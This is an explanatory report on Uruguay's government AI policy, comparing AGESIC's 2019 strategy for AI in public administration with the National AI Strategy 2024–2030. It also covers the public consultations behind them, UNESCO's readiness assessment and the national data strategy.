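# Uruguay's Strategies for Artificial Intelligence: the 2019 Digital Government Strategy and the National Strategy 2024–2030

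## The 2019 strategy for AI in public administration

Uruguay has two government strategies for artificial intelligence (AI). The first dates from 2019 and covers only public administration, meaning the ministries and other state bodies that carry out policy and provide public services. AGESIC, the state's agency for electronic government and the information and knowledge society, wrote it. The second, the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024–2030, followed in November 2024 and also covers the private sector and society as a whole.

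### AGESIC and its powers over other bodies

Parliament created AGESIC by law in December 2005, and a 2006 decree set its objectives, beginning with better services to citizens. It belongs to the Presidency of the Republic but has technical autonomy, according to the Government of Uruguay (2021). Its general direction is set by an honorary board made up of the executive director, one representative of the Presidency and three members appointed by the executive branch. In *Agesic*, a history of the agency for the United Nations Development Programme, Aguirre (2025) points out that its remit is unusually wide for the region. AGESIC or units attached to it handle digital government, cybersecurity, digital health, access to public information and the protection of personal data, which are divided among several institutions elsewhere in the region.

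AGESIC advises other public bodies, writes technical standards for them, audits their compliance and runs shared systems such as the state's web portal. Some of its strongest powers concern information security. A 2008 law authorised its incident response centre, CERTuy, to regulate the protection of the state's critical information assets, according to the preamble to IMPO's *Decreto 451/009* (2009). The government issued decrees when it wanted to bind ministries. A decree in 2009 required every ministry to adopt AGESIC's security policy, and another in 2013 required the central administration to publish its procedures on the state portal. The AI strategy cites no such decree, so its influence over ministries depended on AGESIC's standing and on whatever laws already applied.

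### Where the strategy came from

The 2019 AI strategy grew out of an older programme, the Government of Uruguay's *Plan de Gobierno Digital Uruguay 2020* (2019). AI was introduced as a tool for one of the plan's six lines, "smart government", which has three headings: decisions based on evidence, predictive analytics for proactive services (those the state offers before anyone applies), and intensive use of data and emerging technologies. Barreiro, in *Inteligencia Artificial*, a set of AGESIC slides, cites the plan's definition of smart government as the use of data, information and knowledge as government assets to improve services.

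A second source was international. In 2018 the Digital 9, a group of governments that Uruguay had joined and that now goes by the name Digital Nations, agreed on five objectives for their own use of AI. AGESIC's *AI Strategy for the Digital Government*, the English version of the text, reproduces them:

1. Understand and measure the impact of AI, by developing and sharing tools for the purpose.
2. Be transparent about how and when government uses AI, starting from a clear user need and a public benefit.
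3. Give meaningful explanations of AI decisions, and let people review and challenge them.
4. Share source code, training data and other relevant information as openly as possible, while protecting personal information, system integration, and national security and defence.
5. Train the officials who develop and use AI.

The drafters, AGESIC staff with backgrounds in technology, law, sociology, medicine and other fields, also studied Canada and Italy, which they regarded as pioneers of AI strategies centred on digital government. They read both countries' documents and talked to the experts involved. The strategy doesn't attribute any particular clause to either country, so the extent of the borrowing is hard to judge. The Digital 9's influence is easier to trace, but half of its third objective, the chance to challenge a decision, has no counterpart among Uruguay's nine principles.

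### The consultations and the date

Some sources date the strategy to 2019 and others to 2020 because the consultation began in 2019 and the revised text dates from 2020. AGESIC put the principles out for comment on 1 April 2019, in *Principios Generales sobre el uso de inteligencia artificial para el gobierno digital* (2019), and the whole proposal on 14 May, in *Propuesta de la Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial para el Gobierno Digital* (2019). Comments arrived between 9 April and 25 June. AGESIC thanked most commenters at the time but did not give substantive answers until 10 September 2020. The revised text, AGESIC's *Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial para el Gobierno Digital* (2020), is labelled "Versión 0.2" and is still described on its cover as a proposal for public consultation.

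The strategy was proposed in 2019 and revised in 2020. García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez (2021), in *Análisis de las estrategias nacionales de inteligencia artificial en América Latina*, place publication in 2020 under President Tabaré Vázquez. This is at best partly right. The government changed in March 2020, and AGESIC mentioned the "new authorities" in its September answers, so at least the last stage of the work took place under Vázquez's successor.

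The commenters included the communications regulator URSEC, Microsoft, a unit of the Technological University and a few individuals. DATA Uruguay, a civil society group that works on open data, was the most persistent. Judging by AGESIC's reply, Microsoft wanted a suitable regulatory environment, training and public outreach. AGESIC answered that it would deal with the regulatory environment when it designed a governance model for AI, and that the strategy already covered the rest. It also cited the governance model, which had not yet been written, in five other replies, including those to two commenters who had asked about an ethics committee. When someone proposed a principle on employment, AGESIC pointed to a planning office paper on automation that the strategy mentions in its background chapter.

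AGESIC accepted four of DATA Uruguay's requests. It named academia and civil society among the possible actors in the governance model, and gave academia and local industry a role in training. It also said that future technical guides should cover the role of the people who take part in producing a system's results. DATA Uruguay had warned that some products sold as AI depend on hidden human workers, which matters a good deal if the data are sensitive. The fourth request concerned open code.

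### Four dimensions and nine principles

AGESIC says responsible use has four dimensions that an agency must consider from design to deployment. The ethical dimension is based on transparency about the agency's aims and the information it handles. The legal dimension consists of existing law and international human rights standards. The technical dimension requires sound systems, constant review and audits by impartial third parties. The social dimension requires solutions that serve people and respect their ability to act for themselves. Independent audits are the most demanding of these requirements, and although AGESIC later commits to writing guidelines for them, it does not name an auditor.

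The nine principles would apply, for example, to a ministry that wants a model to select benefit applications for its inspectors to check.

- **Purpose.** The model should complement the inspectors' abilities and make people's lives better.
- **General interest.** The ministry must work specifically on reducing unwanted bias in its data and model, since a skewed model could send inspectors mostly to one neighbourhood.
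- **Human rights.** The system must respect human rights, individual freedoms and diversity.
- **Ethics.** Human beings must resolve any ethical dilemma that comes up.
- **Added value.** The ministry may use AI only where it adds value to the process. If a simple rule does as well, the rule should win.
- **Privacy by design.** Privacy has to be part of the design from the start.
- **Security.** The same goes for the basic principles of information security.

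The last two have a stronger legal basis than the others, because AGESIC treats Uruguay's existing rules on personal data and cybersecurity as components of the strategy. A ministry that ignored these two would break rules that already bind it.

The eighth principle, transparency, gives public bodies two duties. They must make available the algorithms, the data used to train and operate the system, and the tests and validations. They must also disclose, through active transparency (publishing without waiting for a request), every process in which AI helps provide a service or supports a decision. The second duty amounts to a public list of AI uses and would take little effort. The first is far-reaching, since our ministry's training data would be the files of past applicants. When a commenter asked for raw data to be released directly to the public, AGESIC conceded that personal data would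 at least need to be anonymised first. The Digital 9 had written exceptions into their own objective on openness, whereas Uruguay's principle refers only generally to the regulations in force. It also does not specify whether "available" means available to everyone or just to an auditor.

DATA Uruguay also feared that a vague reading of the principle would let agencies offer "explanations" of an algorithm that nobody could use to understand it, so it asked AGESIC to write open code and open data into the principle itself. AGESIC left the principle unchanged and instead added a softer phrase about "promoting" open code and data to one of the later objectives. Elsewhere, the strategy says that the administration will have to decide how much opacity it can tolerate, and in which contexts, including with proprietary software. DATA Uruguay objected that this passage seemed to contradict the rest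 of the document and the country's free software law. AGESIC replied that it would promote open source and assess exceptions case by case, but it kept the passage, which an agency could probably cite to defend buying a closed commercial model.

Responsibility, the ninth, requires every AI system to have a clearly identifiable person responsible for it. The Spanish noun, *responsable*, can also mean an office or a company. AGESIC's *Estrategia de IA para el Gobierno Digital*, the earlier Spanish text, makes this person answerable for the "actions" that derive from the system, while the 2020 revision refers to the "consequences". The revised wording is stronger because it ties the duty to what happens to people. One commenter had asked whether the responsible party would be the developer, the algorithm or the company that hired the developer, but AGESIC said that such detail did not belong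 in a general strategy. For our ministry, this means that somebody must be answerable for a wrongly flagged application, and the ministry has to work out who that is.

### Pillars, objectives and a single number

The strategy has four pillars, with eight objectives and eighteen lines of action between them.

| Pillar | Objective | Lines of action |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | I. Identify the AI ecosystem | Map the actors; run a forum on AI in public administration |
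| Governance | II. Define a governance model | Set roles, standards, decision procedures, indicators and guidelines for impact analysis; promote active transparency |
| Capacity development | III. Build capabilities | Design a training programme; train 100% of central administration bodies; encourage a favourable organisational culture |
| Capacity development | IV. Create spaces for learning | Exchange experience at home and abroad; set up a space for sharing good practice |
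| Use and application | V. Write technical guides | Publish guides on choosing problems and building systems; improve the quality and availability of data |
| Use and application | VI. Promote algorithmic transparency | Set standards for impact analysis, monitoring, audit and explanation; set procedures for publishing how agencies develop and train systems |
| Use and application | VII. Plan for strategic sectors | Draw up action plans; run proofs of concept and pilots |
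| Digital citizenship | VIII. Raise awareness and trust | Run public campaigns; help people know and exercise their digital rights; promote "digital intelligence" |

Only one line of action has a numerical target, to train 100% of central administration bodies. This target is loose because it counts bodies rather than officials, so a ministry might count as trained after a few of its staff had taken a course, and because it depends on a programme that AGESIC had yet to design. Several other lines would produce something an outsider could check for (the map, the governance model, the guides and the sector plans), but "Encourage an organisational culture" would not. The introduction to the governance pillar adds concrete measures, including an AI observatory, a monitor of running projects and a maturity model that yields a single indicator, but none of them reappears as a line of action.

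None of the eighteen lines has a deadline, a budget or a sanction, and none names the body that must carry it out. In May 2019, DATA Uruguay asked for more specific targets with time frames or assigned responsibilities. AGESIC answered sixteen months later that action plans, which it was still defining with the new authorities, would cover these points. The only outside figure for funding is an estimated €1,000,000 a year, given in the entry *AI Strategy for the Digital Government* in the OECD's online catalogue of AI policies. The entry has no breakdown and describes AI policy as part of a broader data initiative, so the sum may well cover more than this strategy.

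### Among the region's early strategies

Uruguay was one of the first countries in Latin America to draw up an AI strategy, though Mexico came earlier. In 2018 the consultancies Oxford Insights and C Minds produced a report for the British embassy with recommendations for a Mexican strategy, and the federal government drew up principles and an impact analysis guide for AI in its own administration. Colombia approved a national policy at the end of 2019, after Uruguay published its proposal in May 2019 but before Uruguay revised it in 2020. In Chile, a Senate committee was still pressing for a strategy in September 2019, in Senado de Chile's *Inteligencia Artificial para Chile* (2019), and the national policy appeared only in December 2021, in Diario Oficial's *Aprueba Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021). Brazil's strategy also dates from 2021. Colombia's policy covered the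 private sector as well, a much larger task than Uruguay had set itself, so the comparison is slightly unfair to Colombia.

García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez compared how the strategies of these five countries and Argentina treated ethics and human rights in their objectives, principles, lines of action and vision. In Uruguay's strategy, they found ethics among the objectives and principles, and human rights among the principles only. The other five strategies all had lines of action devoted to ethics, but they found none in Uruguay's. This seems a little harsh, since Uruguay's second objective includes a line on compliance with agreed ethical principles and its sixth calls for impact analysis and audit. The two researchers concede that their categories involve interpretation and that others could draw them differently. Their summary of Colombia's policy shows a more telling contrast, because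 that policy came with a schedule for tracking the physical and budgetary execution of its actions, which Uruguay's strategy lacked.

Mexico's early start had little effect, as the government that took office at the end of 2018 had not followed up the country's strategy by the time García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez wrote. Uruguay changed government in 2020, and AGESIC lost the only executive director it had ever had. The text of Uruguay's strategy is good evidence of what AGESIC intended before and after that change. Only the agencies' own records can show whether a ministry then published an algorithm or named the person responsible for one.

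## How the national strategy was prepared and what UNESCO's assessment found

The national strategy began as a revision of the 2019 strategy. AGESIC opened the review in June 2023 and held its first dialogue meeting on 28 June, more than four months before Parliament instructed it to write a strategy for the whole country. The meetings were titled "Artificial intelligence: opportunities and challenges of a national strategy", so the agency was already thinking beyond public administration.

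### Article 74 and the Strategic Committee

According to the Government of Uruguay's *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial del Uruguay 2024*, Parliament tasked AGESIC with designing and developing a national AI strategy, based on international standards, for the public and private sectors. Parliament did this in Article 74 of Law 20.212 of 6 November 2023, which also required the strategy to be consistent with the national data strategy, because AI systems depend on data.

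This was a change from 2019, when AGESIC had acted without a specific mandate. At a meeting of experts on 30 June 2023, Javier Barreiro, the agency's former head of information technology and a driving force behind the 2019 strategy, recalled that the drafters had discussed a wider scope but rejected it because of AGESIC's limited powers and the complexity involved (AGESIC, *Mesa de referentes calificados*, 2023). He added that a strategy going beyond digital government would require reviewing what the agency was entitled to do. Article 74 gave AGESIC a mandate to write a strategy covering companies, but not the power to regulate them.

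AGESIC also used Article 74 as the basis for a Strategic Committee for AI and data. The agency's web page *Inteligencia Artificial y Datos* has sections for the committee's objectives, members, institutional framework and meeting reports. In a set of slides, Maneiro, AGESIC's deputy head of information technology, describes the committee as the public sector's. Companies, universities and civil society groups gave their views mainly in the dialogue meetings.

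### The dialogue meetings

| Date in 2023 | Participants | Format |
|---|---|---|
| 28 June and 6 July | About 110 people from state bodies, companies, universities and civil society | Six subgroups each day |
| 30 June | Eleven invited experts, five of them from AGESIC | One discussion |
| 22 August | The public administration's "AI community", mostly officials | Four subgroups |
| 5 September | Mujeres IT, a collective of women in technology, with companies and universities | Four subgroups |

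AGESIC met separately with private technology companies and wrote up the meeting in *Mesa de diálogo Sector privado TI* (2023). UNESCO and CAF, the development bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, helped to run the process. Both provided technical cooperation, moderators and note-takers.

The largest meeting took two days. On the first day, participants gave their general views on the existing strategy, then named problems, opportunities and challenges. On the second, each subgroup took one set of themes from the first day and tried to agree on priorities. The themes were institutions and regulation; human rights, ethics and transparency; training and work; technology and security; research; and data. AGESIC's record, *Mesa de diálogo "Inteligencia Artificial"* (2023), attributes remarks to named people, so readers can easily follow the disagreements.

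One subgroup on 28 June criticized the 2019 text fairly bluntly. An AGESIC official said its structure was hard to understand and that it took the benefits of AI for granted while treating the risks as only potential. DATA Uruguay repeated its 2019 request for measurable objectives and a responsible party for every measure. It also wanted the state to disclose how it paid for AI tools, and wanted a policy that would survive a change of government. INEFOP, the national employment and training institute, also called for specific goals and named parties to carry them out.

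In the same subgroup, the representative of BPS, the social security bank, argued against a rigid strategy and asked for a structure that would answer agencies' questions within a week. Montevideo's city government, by contrast, wanted a shorter document that placed obligations on public bodies.

Participants disagreed more sharply about data. The national human rights institution wanted public bodies to combine their data only where this was necessary and indispensable, and wanted humans to supervise any decision that might violate someone's rights. At the state insurance bank, which competes with private insurers, one staff member complained that strict rules put it at a disadvantage against international companies, and another asked for freedom to use data as needed. These positions are hard to reconcile in a general principle, because uses of data that the insurer considers necessary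 could well fail the human rights institution's test.

People also disagreed about transparency. A researcher from the University of the Republic wanted audits of algorithms and a way of knowing who used them and where. LIDECO, a business association, wanted a guarantee that companies would not have to reveal the core of their business. At the experts' meeting, a lawyer who advises software firms linked the issue to patents, arguing that companies could hardly open up their algorithms while Uruguay's protection of intellectual property lagged behind.

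The experts also discussed whether regulation should cover the private sector. The lawyer thought it should. The technology manager of the software company Genexus was unsure how far it should go, but said that ethics is neither public nor private. An engineer from ANTEL, the state telecommunications company, said that a public firm shouldn't face heavier restrictions than its competitors. This was a practical concern for ANTEL, which was already using AI for credit analysis and customer scoring. He preferred the European approach of judging risk by how a system is used, and cared less about whether the algorithm was transparent.

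Officials had more mundane needs. They sorted their requests by urgency in AGESIC's *Aportes de la Comunidad IA* (2023), the record of the August meeting. One subgroup wanted a practical guide to the existing data protection rules within a year, a regulator for AI within two, and a shared platform and a database of AI projects after that. Its members admitted that suitable rules might already exist without their knowledge. They also suspected that several agencies were buying the same tools separately. Two of the four subgroups made no proposals under the heading of human rights and ethics.

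The Mujeres IT meeting put more weight on the people affected by these systems. Participants in one subgroup, whose discussion appears in AGESIC's *Mesa de diálogo Colectivo Mujeres IT* (2023), asked that people, especially the elderly, always be able to deal with a human being. They wanted the state to set limits on automated decisions, pay for retraining and keep the strategy up to date. They also proposed a national seal for ethical AI, backed by audits. Barreiro had suggested something similar in June as a way for Uruguay to stand out from other countries, and the ANTEL engineer supported the idea as long as the seal did not hold back innovation.

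### From the meetings to the text

According to the strategy, more than 300 people took part, including academics and representatives of over 40 state institutions, 45 private organisations and 11 civil society organisations. These are respectable numbers for a country of about three and a half million, but they only measure attendance, which was uneven. The list for the two-day meeting has sixteen names from the state insurance bank, twice as many as from all the civil society organisations together. The categories are also loose. AGESIC counted LIDECO as civil society and the Internet Society, a non-profit, as private sector.

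The influence of people's requests on the text is harder to establish. In 2020 AGESIC answered each comment on the earlier strategy, so readers could see which requests it accepted. The 2023 records contain what people asked for, and AGESIC calls them input for its technical teams. Tracing a request's influence requires comparing it with the final strategy and then checking whether the idea was already in circulation.

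The AI observatory illustrates the difficulty. Three participants in a single subgroup on 28 June asked for some kind of observatory, and AGESIC launched one in 2024. The Government of Uruguay's *Sixth National Open Government Action Plan 2025* states that the dialogue meetings considered its importance and potential. But the government had already committed to an observatory in its open government plan for 2021–2024, and AGESIC had mentioned one in the 2019 strategy. The meetings may have shaped the observatory or sped it up, but the idea predates them. One academic had also wanted an observatory with more freedom to act than a government office, but the one that opened belongs to AGESIC.

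Employment is better evidence that the consultation influenced the strategy. In 2019, AGESIC did not take up a request for a principle on jobs. Job losses and retraining came up repeatedly in the 2023 meetings, and the final strategy has a separate line of action on the effects of AI on employment. Public debate about generative AI also changed a great deal between 2019 and 2023, so the meetings can't fully explain the addition.

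Montevideo's city government had less success with its request for obligations on public bodies. In the chapter on principles, the national government states that the principles create no legal duties beyond those in existing law, so the new strategy is no stronger than the 2019 one on this point.

The lawyer at the experts' meeting had suggested trial frameworks in which companies could test new systems. Maneiro lists controlled testing environments as the subject of Article 75 of the same law, passed four months later. Nothing in the record links her suggestion to the article. The timing is consistent with a link, but regulators in many countries were setting up such schemes at the time.

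### Recommendations on regulation

AGESIC sent the legislature a report on AI regulation in June 2024, five months before the government approved the strategy. The report's title refers to Article 74 and to the aims of ethical development, protecting human rights and promoting innovation. According to the Government of Uruguay, the report's recommendations fall under three headings: institutions and governance; ethics, human rights and democracy; and responsible innovation.

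These headings cover most of the issues that had divided the participants in 2023. The government describes the report as the work of AGESIC and other public bodies, with contributions from academics and civil society. Its description does not mention companies as contributors, although they had argued at length about regulation the year before. Any rules for the private sector would need the legislature's support, and lawmakers did not have to follow the advice AGESIC gave them in this report.

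### How UNESCO assesses readiness

UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It is not binding, and it applies to countries with very different laws, budgets and technical resources. In paragraph 49, the member states therefore asked UNESCO to develop a method to help each country assess how prepared it is. UNESCO launched this method, the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), in December 2022.

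UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) describes a process that each country may adapt:

1. UNESCO and the government agree to carry out the assessment and secure high-level political support.
2. They form a national team with members from ministries, universities, civil society, the private sector and UNESCO itself.
3. An independent consultant or research organisation coordinates the work and consolidates the answers to a long questionnaire.
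4. The team may meet halfway through to look for missing information.
5. A closing workshop presents a draft report to a wider group and collects comments.
6. UNESCO publishes a country report that describes the situation in each dimension and includes a roadmap, meaning a list of institutions and policies to create or improve.

A country can repeat the exercise later to measure its progress. The questionnaire combines questions that need a written answer with numerical ones, many of which UNESCO can fill in from international databases. According to the *RAM Methodology* of the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA), public sector participants answer the questionnaire, while workshops add the views of companies and civil society. UNESCO's *Chile* (2023), the first country report to appear, opens with an overview of laws and institutions based on the questionnaire.

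UNESCO asks whether a national strategy refers to ethics and human rights and whether its drafters consulted outsiders. It also asks whether the strategy has a detailed implementation plan, a budget and provisions for monitoring. Uruguay's 2019 strategy would do well on ethics, human rights and consultation but fail on the plan and the budget. Another question is whether the government tells people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them in a public service. The 2019 transparency principle is a promise to do something close to this, but that would not be enough for a positive answer.

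### The assessment in Uruguay

Uruguay applied the method in 2023 and, by the government's account, adhered to the Recommendation the same year. UNESCO's consultant for the work, Carolina Aguerre, attended the experts' meeting on 30 June 2023, so the assessment and the revision of the strategy overlapped from an early stage. In 2024, ILIA's staff wrote that they still expected Uruguay's report "in the coming months". The government says the final report was published in October 2024, a month before it approved the strategy.

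The published report came too late to change much in the drafting, but UNESCO could have influenced the text earlier, through its moderators, its consultant or a draft of the report. The sequence is clearer in Chile, where the assessment took less than a year and included workshops with 300 participants in six regions. The Chilean government then updated its national policy in May 2024. According to ILIA, the new policy incorporated all of UNESCO's recommendations, including stronger data protection and cybersecurity laws and a specialised body to oversee AI policy.

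The background chapter of Uruguay's strategy includes the date of UNESCO's report but none of its findings or recommendations. It also includes national figures on many of the same subjects, and the table shows some of these beside the five dimensions of UNESCO's assessment method. The government selected these figures, and they do not represent UNESCO's conclusions.

| Dimension | What UNESCO asks about | What the government reports |
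|---|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory | AI strategy and regulation, data protection, procurement, access to information | Since 2022 the data protection authority has had the power to set criteria for automated processing of personal data |
| Social and cultural | Equality, public trust, environment, health, culture | No figures on public trust or culture among the national indicators |
| Scientific and educational | Research spending and output, AI talent, teaching | In 2024 a school programme on computational thinking and AI reached 74% of pupils in the last three years of public primary school |
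| Economic | Jobs that need AI skills, company spending on AI, high-tech exports | High-tech exports were 0.8% of trade (75th in the world); exports of information and communication services were 7.9% (7th) |
| Technological and infrastructural | Connectivity, data centres, standards, statistics | 90% of people aged 14 and over used the internet in 2022 |

The economic figures show that Uruguay sells a lot of software and services but few high-tech goods. Its connectivity is also strong. The assessment contains much less about how people regard the use of AI in decisions about them, or how well agencies follow existing rules. Internet access is easier to measure, and the government has good results to report on it.

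### How far to trust the results

UNESCO's method relies heavily on the government it assesses. Officials answer much of the questionnaire, and governments can update the figures UNESCO has filled in. AGESIC organised the consultation on the national strategy and led its drafting, so it had an interest in the country's preparations looking good. The independent consultant and the workshops are a check on this, but a weaker one if outsiders lack the evidence to challenge official answers. Such evidence is hard to get when only the agencies know what systems they use.

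UNESCO says it does not intend to rank countries, although its method, the RAM, allows comparisons on particular topics. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) discusses the RAM as an attempt to take local conditions seriously, and points out that the more closely a method follows those conditions, the harder it becomes to compare countries.

Existing rankings of AI readiness disagree widely. Levy Yeyati compared five well-known indices and found an average correlation of 0.47, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. Adding two newer indices lowered the average to 0.33. Some of the disagreement arises because the indices cover different countries and years, but much of it arises because they define readiness differently. Uruguay does well in indices that reward digital public services and less well in those that count patents and research papers.

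Uruguay's rank varies accordingly between indexes. Uruguay XXI, the country's investment and export promotion agency, reported that Uruguay ranked 35th in the world and second in Latin America in a 2019 index of government readiness for AI. The Global Index on Responsible AI, which the government cites in the strategy, ranks it 19th in the world and second in South America. The Network Readiness Index's *Uruguay* (2025) ranks it 48th of 127 economies, but that index covers digital technology in general. ECLAC's *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) Reconfirms Chile, Brazil and Uruguay* (2024) lists the three countries as regional "pioneers" among the 19 assessed.

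Uruguay's governance score on the ILIA index nearly doubled, from 35.19 out of 100 in the 2023 edition to 69.43 in the 2024 edition, and its governance rank rose from eighth to third, according to the index's *Ficha Uruguay* (2024). Over the same period, its score for research, adoption and development fell from 75.95 to 66.68. Part of the governance gain came from international engagement, where its score rose from 0 to 50. The 2023 zero is hard to take literally, since Uruguay had belonged to the Digital 9 since 2018. The organisers presented the 2024 results in September, two months before the government approved the national strategy, so the strategy's implementation cannot explain the higher governance score.

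## What the national AI strategy, the data strategy and the Montevideo Declaration say

The Strategic Committee approved the national strategy in November 2024, according to Convergencialatina's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (2024). AGESIC set up this committee itself, so the strategy is an administrative policy without the force of a law or decree. The agency put a draft out for comment from 16 September to 21 October. Seventeen organisations and individuals sent 28 proposals, which AGESIC split into 78 contributions. According to the Government of Uruguay's *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial del Uruguay 2024-2030*, AGESIC accepted 63% of them in whole or in part and left some others for a later implementation roadmap.

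The national AI strategy's general objective is to use AI for sustainable development and inclusive growth, to benefit people, the economy and public management. This is much broader than the aim AGESIC set for public administration in 2019. The three specific objectives cover a governance framework, the national capacities AI requires, and the use of AI for development. Each has its own chapter of actions, called an axis.

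The guiding principles cover companies as well as public bodies. They add no legal duties, and the government describes them as the minimum measures and practices for putting existing law into effect. An entry in the OECD's online catalogue, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024–2030* (2025), therefore overstates the strategy's force by describing it as setting rules for how AI should be developed and used. Some of the content is still binding, because Article 74 makes the principles of the 2008 data protection law part of the strategy, and these already apply to everyone who handles personal data. The government relies on United Nations principles on business and human rights for companies' wider responsibilities. Under these, firms should avoid violating human rights, check their effects on people and repair any harm. A firm that ignored the UN principles would break Uruguayan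 law only if it also broke some other rule.

### Ten principles in place of nine

| 2024 principle | Closest principle of 2019 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being and sustainable development | Purpose | Adds inclusive growth and protection of the environment |
| Strengthening democracy | None | Covers elections, free expression and disinformation |
| Dignity and human rights | Human rights; ethics | Extends to companies; adds human oversight and remedies |
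| Equity and non-discrimination | General interest | Names vulnerable groups; covers people's tendency to trust algorithms too much |
| Personal data and privacy | Privacy by design | Lists duties such as impact assessments and data protection officers |
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency | Replaces a list of items to publish with a general standard |
| Responsibility and accountability | Responsibility | Replaces one identifiable person with a group of "AI actors" |
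| Reliability and security | Security | Adds accuracy, consistency and recovery from failures |
| Responsible and safe innovation | None | Combines support for research with safeguards from the design stage |
| Many interested parties | None | Gives companies, civil society, technical experts and academia a part in governance |

The 2019 principle of added value has no counterpart in the 2024–2030 strategy. The new strategy mentions bringing AI into processes that can benefit from it, but as an aim, no longer as a condition agencies must meet.

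In 2019, the principle on ethics required humans to resolve any ethical dilemma. It now requires them to supervise the results whenever AI makes or supports a decision, which covers many more cases. The National Strategy 2024–2030 does not define supervision, even for high-risk systems, so an inspector who glances at a list of benefit applications flagged by AI might well count as supervising the results.

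### Transparency and responsibility compared

The 2019 transparency principle listed things to make available, while the 2024 text sets a standard. Those who build or operate AI must provide meaningful information that suits the context, makes the results intelligible and allows the people affected to challenge them. They must balance this with other rights that may be involved. People must also know when AI is in use and, where technically feasible and appropriate, be able to identify AI-generated content.

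This is better for an applicant wrongly flagged by our ministry's model because she should get an explanation good enough to contest the result. The Digital 9 had agreed on this in 2018, but Uruguay's first principles lacked it. However, the applicant loses the explicit claim to the algorithm, the training data and the test results. The balancing clause also helps a supplier that wants secrecy, since intellectual property is one of the rights the supplier could invoke.

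The 2019 duty to disclose every use of AI is also weaker. The government now refers agencies to the 2008 law on access to public information. That law requires agencies to publish some information unasked, but the drafters no longer list AI processes as part of it. The principle itself now includes the free software law and the use of open AI models as fundamental to transparency in state systems, an addition that AGESIC had refused DATA Uruguay in 2020.

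The first strategy required a clearly identifiable person to answer for each system's consequences. The second makes "AI actors" responsible, a term it takes from the OECD for everyone with an active role in a system's life cycle. They must ensure that the system works properly and respects all the principles, and must designate the people and mechanisms that keep it auditable and its datasets traceable. There may still be a named person, but that person's task is to maintain an audit trail. Where appropriate, laws, regulations or contracts are to define each actor's share of responsibility. This at least partly answers the commenter who asked about it in 2019, and it suits systems with several suppliers, but it is less useful to our applicant, who wants to know whom to complain to.

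### Twelve lines and seventy actions

| Axis | Line (number of actions) | Main actions |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Institutions (3) | Design a national governance model; adjust public bodies' powers to supervise AI and handle complaints; develop the observatory of AI in the state |
| Governance | Regulation (12) | Find gaps in the law; consider bans on unacceptable uses; write sector rules, a procurement policy and audit models; set up regulatory trials |
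| Governance | International work (5) | Take part in forums; adopt international standards; seek cooperation funds |
| Capacities | Infrastructure (5) | Plan advanced digital infrastructure; build a shared AI platform for state bodies; arrange access to high-performance computing networks |
| Capacities | Data (4) | Produce training datasets that reflect Uruguay; open public data; ease safe access to private data |
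| Capacities | Cybersecurity (3) | Research threats from AI; adapt the national framework; write guidelines for secure design |
| Capacities | Talent (6) | Survey training needs; teach AI from early education onwards; help universities keep specialists |
| Sustainable development | Economic sectors (3) | Help firms adopt AI, especially small ones; promote investment and open-source systems |
| Sustainable development | Research and innovation (8) | Encourage research centres and start-up incubators; study AI's social, economic and environmental effects |
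| Sustainable development | Society (9) | Train different groups of the population; run campaigns on rights; address the needs of children, older people and people with disabilities |
| Sustainable development | Public management (6) | Plan the adoption of AI; train officials, legislators and the justice system; set up indicators |
| Sustainable development | Employment (6) | Forecast effects by sector; retrain workers; set up talks with employers and unions |

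Regulation has the most actions, and probably the most important ones. The government wants rules that vary with risk, as the engineer from ANTEL had urged in 2023. It also plans to identify by national consensus the uses of AI that society finds unacceptable, and would then consider bans or moratoria. Other actions deal with intellectual property, civil liability, and the use of AI in public security. The officials who had asked for an AI regulator did not get a commitment to one, but the actions do include the shared platform they requested, in the form of a centralised AI infrastructure open to all state bodies.

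Infrastructure will be expensive, and the government acknowledges that the size of the economy and the national budget make it a major challenge. The national supercomputing centre, ClusterUY, has 2,240 processor cores and 100,352 graphics processor cores. A single data-centre graphics card has thousands of graphics cores, so the centre's total is equivalent to a few dozen cards at most. This is useful for research but far too little to train a large language model, so the planned agreements on access to computing elsewhere have practical importance.

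None of the seventy actions has a deadline, a budget or a numerical target, and none names the institution that must carry it out. The 2019 strategy had a single target, on training. The new strategy replaces it with a promise of a comprehensive training plan for state personnel, which appears under both talent and public management. The adaptation of the cybersecurity framework also appears twice. Only one action suggests possible indicators, such as the adoption of AI, public satisfaction with services and the number of jobs created, but it gives no baseline or target for any of them. The strategy aims to attract money from investors and cooperation funds but gives no amounts.

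### Monitoring and revision

The implementation roadmap is supposed to fill these gaps with deadlines, responsible institutions, specific goals and indicators. In 2020, AGESIC promised action plans for the same purpose.

Once the roadmap exists, the institution leading each action must report on its progress every six months through a public monitoring tool. The government also promises to share results regularly and to carry out a mid-term review. It sets no date for the roadmap or the review, though the midpoint of the 2024–2030 period falls in 2027. The institutions assess their own progress, with no outside evaluator and no penalty for a missing report. Still, the public reports would let outsiders see which institution had fallen behind, as long as the roadmap assigned each action to one.

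### The data strategy

AGESIC wrote the data strategy alongside the AI strategy and coordinated it with the same committee. More than 120 people contributed, but the public had only two weeks to comment, from 22 October to 4 November 2024. The Government of Uruguay's *Estrategia Nacional de Datos del Uruguay 2030* aims to make data available for public decisions, innovation, economic growth and democratic accountability, while protecting personal data and preserving digital sovereignty (roughly, the country's control over its own data and systems).

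The strategy has seven principles:

1. a focus on people
2. the value of data
3. quality
4. availability, exchange and openness
5. privacy and security
6. responsible innovation
7. the participation of many interested parties

The fourth is the most demanding because it requires data to be digital and in open formats by default, within the limits of data protection law. With it, the government also wants companies to move from reusing public data to producing data that others can use, at least in strategic sectors.

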